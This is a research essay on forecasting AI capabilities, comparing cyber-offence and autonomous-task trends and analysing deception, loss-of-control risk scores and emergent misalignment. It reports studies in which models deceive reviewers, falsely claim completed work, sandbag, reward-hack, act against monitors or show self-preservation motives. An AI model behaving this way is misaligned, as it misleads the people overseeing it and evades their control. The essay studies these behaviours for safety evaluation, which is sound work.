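Cyber offence and autonomous work have the most data of all the dangerous skills, so they are the best pair for testing the rival views. If one general ability raises every skill, cyber scores should rise in step with general benchmark scores and with the length of task that models can complete. If hacking depends on a narrower group of skills, cyber scores could rise faster or slower than those measures.

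Cyber offence and autonomous work overlap, though. A realistic attack on a company's network is itself a long task, and METR measures time horizons mainly with software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's results would therefore correlate somewhat with cyber scores even if hacking skill were only weakly related to skill at other long tasks.

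### Time horizons in different domains

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but uses the length of a task as the measure of its difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds of success. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is then about a fifth of the length at which it succeeds half the time, so it matters which of the two a study reports.

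In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons across nine benchmarks. Horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Those for operating a computer desktop or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, but it is a separate system and so is weak evidence about how skills develop within one model.

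Similar growth from different starting points roughly matches the one-ability view's prediction. But METR warned that each benchmark's result was noisy. None of the nine benchmarks tested hacking, though METR listed a cyber benchmark among possible future experiments.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

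### Cyber time horizons

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks in June 2025. The best models had a time horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software. The cyber horizon was doubling about every five months. This first attempt was rough because Peters estimated most of the human times with help from AI and each model tried each task only once.

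Peters then helped to set up a non-profit group, Lyptus Research, which repeated the study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the group found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both studies start in 2019, but the doubling time since then is nearly twice as long in the second study, so the estimate depends on the choice of tasks and human completion times.

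AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its own cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table lists these results alongside the doubling times for software that METR (2026) published in January and AISI's own estimate from METR's data. None of the figures include Mythos Preview.

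| Period and success rate | Software and research tasks | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 50% success | 6.5 months (METR) | 9.8 months (Lyptus Research) |
| Since 2023 (software) or 2024 (cyber), 50% success | 4.3 months (METR) | 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) |
| Since late 2024, 80% success | 4.2 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 4.7 months (AISI) |

Software horizons grew slightly faster in every row. The last row is the fairest comparison because the period and success rate match. The gap there is too small to trust, because leaving out a single model can put AISI's cyber figure anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Up to February 2026, there is no sign that cyber skill was improving faster than autonomous work.

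Cyber offence probably lagged behind autonomous work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but only about three hours on Lyptus Research's cyber tasks. That gap is two doublings, or about 11 months at Lyptus Research's recent doubling rate. But METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gap could be anywhere from about five months to two years. Lyptus Research also limited how much text the model could process on each task, which probably lowered its score.

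*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives another reason to trust METR's estimated growth rates more than the time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those task times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

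### The break in the trend

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well above AISI's cyber trend. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap on how much text it could process that AISI considers low. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

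AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

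A score matrix with one row for Mythos Preview would also hide the clear improvement between its two versions, which happened without a new release.

Whether cyber offence and autonomous work emerged together depends on the threshold for each skill and the gap allowed between them. Suppose the threshold for autonomous work is a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, and the threshold for cyber offence is one full success on the cyber range "The Last Ones". Opus 4.6 reached the autonomous work threshold in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached the cyber threshold in April. The two skills therefore emerged together if a three-month gap is allowed, but not if they have to appear in the same model. If the threshold for autonomous work is one hour instead, they emerged about a year apart. Nobody set these thresholds in advance, and because the range is a 20-hour task, success on it partly measures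 autonomous work.

Later models passed a harder test just as abruptly. AISI built a range called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the size of the break. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. (Its separate domain-specific cyber index uses 34.) It then fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was.

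| Model | Months ahead of the cyber trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the size of the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain. The Mythos Preview figure is for the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. An earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw no difference between the two models were looking at that version's results.

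The index partly overlaps with the other evidence because it includes AISI's capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, as well as scores that Lyptus Research collected on two other benchmarks. AISI's trend and Epoch's are therefore based partly on the same tests. Some scores come from the developers' own reports, and the benchmarks differ in how many attempts they allow, with one allowing a single attempt and another sixteen.

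Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because the test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 real software flaws can lead to the full success it requires. The results didn't change much with any maximum of 50% or more.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, along with AISI's ranges and a test on financial contracts. Researchers released both benchmarks only after Anthropic announced the model. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 was hard to see on the older benchmarks, several of which top models had nearly maxed out.

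### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it look about as closely related as any two skills could be, but they improved at different times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear jump in the ability of Anthropic's models to exploit software flaws. The models were given known flaws, so they didn't have to find them. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's flaws in the intended way, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview took full control of the software in 21 cases, which no other model did in any case on the same setup.

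For the financial contracts, the researchers counted the simulated money each model stole. Since Claude Opus 4.5, this total has doubled every 0.7 months, far faster than any time horizon has doubled. But the updated test had only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview's advantage came largely from being the only model to exploit all of them. METR had also found, in a set of freelance coding jobs, that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it. Money is therefore a poor measure for comparing growth in cyber skill with growth in other skills.

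The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Across 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

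The one-ability view can explain this if exploits are simply harder. It can less easily explain a later result from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' cyber skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
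| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |

Evasion hardly changed, although it started lowest and had the most room to improve. If general ability raised every cyber skill, a model so much better at whole attacks should have gained more than one point on evasion. Evasion scores may rise very slowly with general ability, or evasion may depend on something that the developer's training did not improve.

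### Was cyber ahead of general ability?

General ability may also have sped up, so a seven-month lead over the cyber trend doesn't show that cyber skill ran ahead of it. The best evidence of a general speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models have gained general capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement.

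Mythos Preview appeared six months after October 2025. At twice the old speed, those six months would bring a year's worth of progress and put a model six months ahead of the old general trend. The low and high ends of the interval for the speedup give leads of about 2 and 12 months. Epoch estimated a cyber lead of 7 months, with an interval of 3 to 13, so general acceleration could account for nearly all of that lead.

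This comparison is rough because it assumes that the speed doubled at once. If the acceleration built up gradually, the general lead in April would have been smaller. METR's estimate also covers one developer, while Epoch's trend covers several. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

METR's time horizons don't reliably show whether Mythos Preview was less exceptional in autonomous software work than in cyber. AISI estimates that adding the model to the software trend shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, which makes it look much less exceptional on software. But METR tested the early version, which was also less exceptional on cyber than the later one. When METR added the model, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's lead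 in autonomous work could therefore have been larger than the trend shows.

Skill at exploits, taken alone, may have improved faster than general ability. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 2.6% of the roughly 584 flaws in ExploitGym that Epoch treats as exploitable, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 27%. If ExploitGym's slope on the general index's curve were 0.21, the value Epoch gives for ARC-AGI, that gain would require a rise of 12.5 points on the index, or about ten months of progress at 15 points a year. The two models came out two months apart, so even progress at double that rate would cover only four of those ten months. General ability could explain the whole gain only if success at exploits rises unusually steeply with the index, or if Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement on Opus 4.6 in everything.

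By the autumn, common tests could no longer show which skill was ahead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on two of them, with 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

### Did Anthropic train for it?

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. This statement is the most direct evidence available on whether a dangerous skill came from general progress or from deliberate training.

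"Explicitly" could still allow training on tasks that use many of the same skills, such as diagnosing crashes and fixing security bugs. Anthropic knows what went into the training, but it didn't publish a test of exploit writing before and after a round of coding training. In the experiments on transfer between skills, the amount of transfer also varied widely with the starting model and the training tasks.

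GPT-5.5, from a different developer, was also above the cyber trend, so the cause was probably not specific to Anthropic. But this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both developers were improving their models' general ability and had customers who would pay for better coding.

On Anthropic's account, a safety team that tested for exploits only after deliberate training in hacking would not have tested Mythos Preview. The case for also testing models that haven't had such training holds even if Anthropic's training helped more than its account implies.

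### What forecasts would have said in March 2026

In March 2026 the best public models could do many separate cyber tasks but not whole attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found that the model did well on short, well-defined problems but completed none of the long scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Mythos Preview later completed 29% of them.

A trend line would have given the most specific forecast. A three-hour cyber horizon that doubles every 5.7 months grows to just under four hours in two months, which would have meant a modest improvement by April. On Epoch's index, the trend would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until about November. Cyber skill did keep growing quickly, as the trend implied, but a developer who used the trend to schedule a new test would have been seven months late.

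Trend forecasts for autonomous work were too slow as well. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. (The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to the original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks.)

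A general index would have correctly ranked exploiting flaws as harder than finding them, and due later, because models already did well at finding flaws and badly at exploiting them. But it could not have given a reliable date, because exploit scores were still too close to zero. Forecasting earlier dates would also have required knowing that general progress had sped up, which METR reported only in November.

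A relatedness network would have had even less data. If the pass mark in the Firefox test had been a hundred working attacks, no model would have passed, so there would have been no density to calculate. If the pass mark had been one, Opus 4.6 would have been the only Anthropic model known to pass, and its other skills would have determined every link to the tested skill, as Model 6's did for deception in the invented network.

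The forecaster could have used capture-the-flag exercises as a stand-in. The network would then probably have ranked exploits close to coding, which would have helped in deciding what to test next. But anyone who knew that exploits involve a lot of programming could have made the same connection. If the network had treated hacking as a single skill, the forecaster would also have expected evasion to improve soon, and Irregular's later results give little support for that.

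The best warning in March probably came from partial scores. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's cyber ranges. Models completed more steps when given more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 already completed half of "The Last Ones" on average. Counting only completed attacks would have given every model a score of zero until April.

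## Deception as an ability and as an inclination

If evaluators switch off a model's cyber safeguards and it still can't write a working exploit, it probably lacks the skill. Deception results are harder to interpret because most tests record only whether a model deceived, which mixes its ability to deceive with its inclination, or propensity, to do so. This makes deception scores hard to use in a score matrix.

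Suppose evaluators count how often a model misleads a reviewer without the reviewer noticing. That rate is

successful deception = chance of trying × chance of success when it tries

Three invented models get the same result.

| Model | Tries to deceive | Succeeds when it tries | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

A relatedness network would treat these models as equal, although Model C would become by far the most dangerous if further training made it try more often. The recorded rate can also stay the same while the ability improves, as it would if each new model were twice as good at deceiving but tried half as often. Deception would then look unrelated to coding even if the two abilities had improved together.

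The invented network of six models avoided this problem because its deception test included instructions to deceive. But a model can refuse such instructions, and its score then depends on inclination again.

### The abilities that deception needs

To mislead people, a model has to work out what they know and what they will conclude. In Hagendorff's experiments, newer models did much better than older ones at tasks about false beliefs and deception. The prompts described what each character knew and set a goal that only deception would achieve, so *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) treats the results as evidence of ability and not of a deceptive aim that arose in the model. Shkolnikov makes the same point about a simulation in which GPT-4 traded shares on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but the prompt supplied the role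 and the pressure to make money.

Persuasion is a related ability that evaluators can measure on people. For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), 8,913 people discussed topics such as nuclear power with models instructed to shift their opinions. The models succeeded in 41% to 63% of conversations. More capable models generally did better, though the link was loose. OpenAI's o4-mini beat Claude Sonnet 4 on most of the general benchmarks but persuaded people less often (54% against 63%). A model can also persuade honestly, so persuasiveness is only part of what deception requires.

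To keep up a lie, a model also has to stay consistent, and one slip can ruin the lie, just as one error can fail the multi-step tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Long autonomous tasks require similar consistency, since the model has to keep track of what it did earlier.

Shkolnikov describes a model that evaluators ask to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If they then ask for the number several times, each time from exactly the same state, the model may give different answers, so its answer doesn't prove that it had chosen a number beforehand. Similarly, a model's later explanation of a false statement isn't good evidence that it had planned to deceive, even if the explanation is consistent with the statement.

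Finally, a model may be able to recognise that it is being tested, and this ability affects measurements of inclination as well. If models get better at recognising tests and behave well only when they recognise one, their measured inclination to deceive will fall while their behaviour in real use stays the same.

### Do stronger models deceive more?

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts, but one added an inducement to deceive, such as a reward for finishing or a gap in the checks. In one example, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the model can either admit this or claim to have downloaded the file. The model has seen the error message, so a false claim is unlikely to be an honest mistake. An AI judge decided which answers were deceptive and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100.

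The table shows how often each model deceived without an inducement and then with one.

| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5% → 46% | 11% → 27% | 6% → 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
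| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on an ordinary benchmark of the same kind of work. On tool-use tasks, stronger models generally deceived less under inducement. On coding tasks, stronger models showed a weak tendency to deceive more. A forecaster who knew only that the next model would be more capable therefore could not predict whether it would deceive more or less.

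The developer seems to matter at least as much as capability. Claude models deceived more in coding than GPT models of similar coding ability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had nearly the same deception rates throughout, although their capability scores differ. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude models have a distinctive profile on ordinary benchmarks. Because the nine models come from five developers, any trend with capability could largely reflect differences between developers.

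The long tasks are the least informative about capability. Five of the nine models deceived in more than 90% of them under inducement, so their rates could differ only slightly. Some of those cases may not be deception, because facts changed during the tasks and a model that has lost track of a correction can also file a false report.

The choice of test conditions would also change a network. If deceiving in half of the long tasks counted as having the skill, four models would have it without inducements and eight with them. Adding more inducements wouldn't show which figure is right, because it can also reduce deception. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5, going from one inducement to four cut deception from 59% to 19%, while open refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combined inducements made the manipulation obvious enough to trigger the model's safeguards.

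### A score that multiplies motive, capability and evasion

If dangerous behaviour needs both ability and inclination, evaluators could measure them separately and then combine them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, do this for the risk that a model escapes human control:

risk score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

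The score is the product of three factors, motive, capability and evasion, so a low value on any one keeps the score low. Each factor runs from 0 to 1 and averages several of 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks. Motive includes self-preservation and sycophancy, capability includes autonomy and hacking, and evasion includes deception and awareness of being watched. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.11. Training that halved its motive would halve the score without changing its capability.

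Huang and colleagues compared the scores of 13 models with how often those models completed a harmful task undetected in 20 simulated scenarios. The correlation was 0.84 across models but 0.57 across all pairs of a model and a scenario, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation in results across those pairs.

If the 13 models were independent, a correlation of 0.84 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of them are versions of Qwen, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, and the instructions in some scenarios supplied the harmful goal. This design made some correlation likely. Both sets of measurements came from the same existing models, so the result is not yet a forecast about a later model.

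A relatedness network would need the correlations among the 13 aspects, which the main results don't include. Those correlations would be hard to trust anyway, because there are so few models and about four of the 78 pairs would look significant by chance. The data can support a rough ranking of models by risk but can't show which aspects are related.

The separate scores are still useful because they show that a model's ability to deceive can differ from its inclination to do so. Situational awareness averaged 0.71, while sandbagging averaged 0.18 and sabotage 0.21. These scores come from different tests and aren't on a common scale, but the contrast also appears between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of its situation and rarely acted against its monitors, whereas Gemini 3 Pro acted against them much more often.

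Two comparisons within the Qwen family are stronger evidence because each changes one thing at a time. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive scores of three models by 18% to 33%, along with some of their capabilities. Fine-tuning another model against its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, while its average on five ordinary benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. So ability and inclination can rise together, but training can also reduce the inclination without reducing the ability much.

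### When training on one bad habit spreads others

Training can also make inclinations worse, including ones it never targeted. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, then asked them eight questions on other subjects. The models gave harmful answers to those questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or unpopular tastes in art, and through reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat the grading.

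Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of misalignment is predictable. They fine-tuned several open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. They put 822 ordinary user requests to each fine-tuned model, and an AI judge scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each request lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activations. Requests closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

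This is probably the closest thing to a measure of relatedness for inclinations, and it uses information from before the fine-tuning. But the correlation somewhat overstates how well the measure predicts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported each model's best-performing layer. The measure also failed on finer differences. When a few random tokens added to a question changed how harmful the answers were, distance barely predicted the change.

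Researchers disagree about why the harm spreads. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate villains from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad examples brings out that persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When they artificially strengthened single features in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned, which is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. They also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

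*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a similar account and cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on different data developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. If that held generally, many bad inclinations would share one cause and should appear together.

Li and colleagues found that it doesn't hold generally. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction learned from insecure code raised them to 15.3%. When the researchers rewrote the same content in another format, such as turning advice into code, the effect fell by about half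 on average.

The two accounts may be compatible, since similar training sets could bring out the same persona and very different ones could bring out something else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the harm spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict which questions are affected. On either account, a forecaster has to know what the fine-tuning data contained.

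### Do inclinations have a structure of their own?

Inclinations appear to correlate across models much as abilities do. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and willingness to accept correction. One component accounted for 60% of the variation, and the next for only 8%. Strategic deception scores followed the main component most closely, sharing 93% of their variation with it. Self-preservation had almost no relation to the other behaviours.

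Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the pattern could arise because developers train for all these behaviours at once, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. Their ranking fits that explanation. The five best-behaved models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the three worst came from Mistral, and Mistral's largest model did worse than its smallest. If the explanation is right, a developer might not be able to test a few behaviours and infer the others.

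The relation between models' inclinations and their general capability is even less settled. In Petrova and Burden's data, better behaviour correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *PropensityBench*, how often models chose a forbidden tool barely correlated with their general capability (0.10). In the safetywashing study, more capable models were more sycophantic. These studies tested different models and behaviours, but a forecaster can't rely on a link that changes direction between studies.

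An inclination may carry over more between subjects than between kinds of task. PropensityBench tests several subjects with the same set-up, in which the safe tool keeps failing and only the forbidden one works. Across 11 of its models, the rates for biology and cybersecurity correlate at about 0.92. When Xu and colleagues varied the kind of task, this pattern largely disappeared. Under inducement, their nine models' rates for coding correlate at −0.17 with those for using tools and −0.19 with those for long tasks. The rates for using tools and long tasks correlate at 0.56, but with nine models that could be chance. The effect of data format on emergent misalignment also suggests that the kind of task matters.

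Even small details of a test's set-up can affect the results. In PropensityBench, o4-mini chose the forbidden tool in 16% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59% when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about its consequences were the same. In a network, the effects of such details could easily look like links between inclinations.

The categories may also be too broad. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with users' mistakes and praising them too much are separable inside a model, so reducing one may not reduce the other. Training can also push two bad inclinations in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same training methods reduced reward hacking (gaming a test to get a high score) but increased sycophancy.

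Some studies have tried to measure the inclination to deceive without giving the model a goal. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used harmless prompts and scored models separately for deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour. In most models, both scores rose as the questions became more complex. This might mean that intention drives behaviour, but harder questions also cause more mistakes, which could raise both scores.

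### What could be forecast

The ability to deceive is easier to forecast than the inclination. Its component skills resemble ones that have tended to improve with general capability, and developers can test them under instruction before a model can combine them. But a model that can infer what a reviewer believes will still fail at long deceptions if it can't keep its account consistent.

Forecasting the inclination to deceive requires knowing which behaviours training rewarded, what the fine-tuning examples looked like, and whether the model could score well by cheating. Even a developer with this information would be predicting something reversible, since the next round of training can remove the inclination or bring it back. Co-emergence therefore applies much better to the ability to deceive than to the inclination.

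A developer could forecast when models will become able to deceive, and measure their inclination to do so again after every round of training. Once a model can deceive, a low rate of deception is only weak evidence that the next version will rarely deceive, because a small amount of fine-tuning on something other than deception may change that rate.

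## Forecasting the skills of models not yet built

Forecasting when models will be able to deceive, or to break into a defended computer network, means predicting the skills of models that nobody has trained yet. A relatedness network could fit the scores of every existing model and still fail on the next one. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from predictions about newer models that used only earlier data.

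### Predicting a new model from a few of its scores

BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicts the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The table has 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells. BenchPress stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%, then treats each score as a sum:

predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction from two factors

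The offsets account for differences in models' overall strength and benchmarks' difficulty. The two factors capture how some models do relatively better on certain kinds of test. The researchers chose two factors because that number recovered hidden scores best. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error in estimating them was 4.6 points.

In another test, they revealed a few scores for each of 27 models and predicted the rest, using only those scores and data from models released earlier.

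| Own scores revealed | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with no error. If a model has 21 scores and the researchers reveal ten, its median error is the smallest of the other eleven errors. The researchers also left out any score that the method couldn't predict from the earlier data.

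Predictions that are off by around five points are still useful to a developer that has just trained a model and wants to save on testing. But an unbuilt model has no scores, so BenchPress could not estimate its offset or its factors, and the formula would give little more than the average score of past models on each benchmark. For a new leading model, that forecast would usually be lower than the best existing model's score.

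### Do closely related benchmarks help?

The BenchPress researchers tested whether closely related benchmarks help predict each other's scores. For each benchmark, they removed every other benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more, then predicted its hidden scores again. The errors rose by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.001), so closely related benchmarks contain information that the other benchmarks can't fully replace.

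Removing all the benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference. A safety team that needs a substitute for a missing hacking test should therefore check which scores have moved together in the past, rather than assume another security test is best.

General ability could explain part of the result, because benchmarks that correlate strongly with others may also measure general ability best. Removing the same number of benchmarks at random would show how much of the rise comes from the particular links.

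Errors also rose when the researchers removed the models most similar to the one they were predicting. They warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model with an unusual mix of skills. A model trained mainly for hacking could have such a mix.

### Forecasts that don't need the new model's scores

An earlier method went part of the way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores on ordinary benchmarks, and three accounted for about 97%. The method has two steps:

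capability = a × log(training compute) + b

score on a harder task = S-shaped curve of capability

The constants a and b differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same computing power. The S-shaped curve is the same for all families, so the researchers could fit it to many weak models at once. They accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. Programming scores weighed heavily in both predictions, which fits the idea that coding and autonomous work are linked. The researchers also published some of their formulas before testing them on newer models, and the formulas stayed accurate for several abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

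The GPT-4 prediction still needed GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. A forecaster could use an unbuilt model's planned computing power instead. But Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this would ignore improvements in training methods and so forecast too little progress.

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts from the release date, so they needed no other information about the new model. They tested several methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time fitting the method to earlier models and predicting how well the best later models would score.

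| Forecast from the release date | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| A separate trend for each benchmark | 12.5 points |
| Through users' ratings of the models | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component of the other benchmarks | 8.2 points |

Forecasting general capability and then converting it into benchmark scores was more accurate than forecasting each benchmark from its own trend. This is good support for the one-ability view, though the test included few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. The researchers used just one component, so they didn't test whether links between particular skills would reduce the error further. Zhu found a small gain from extra factors, but only in existing models.

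Trends are also unreliable for many individual tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026, using the version based on users' ratings. A public survey had just asked for forecasts on the same three benchmarks and two others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

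| Benchmark | Score when survey began | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer desktop) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

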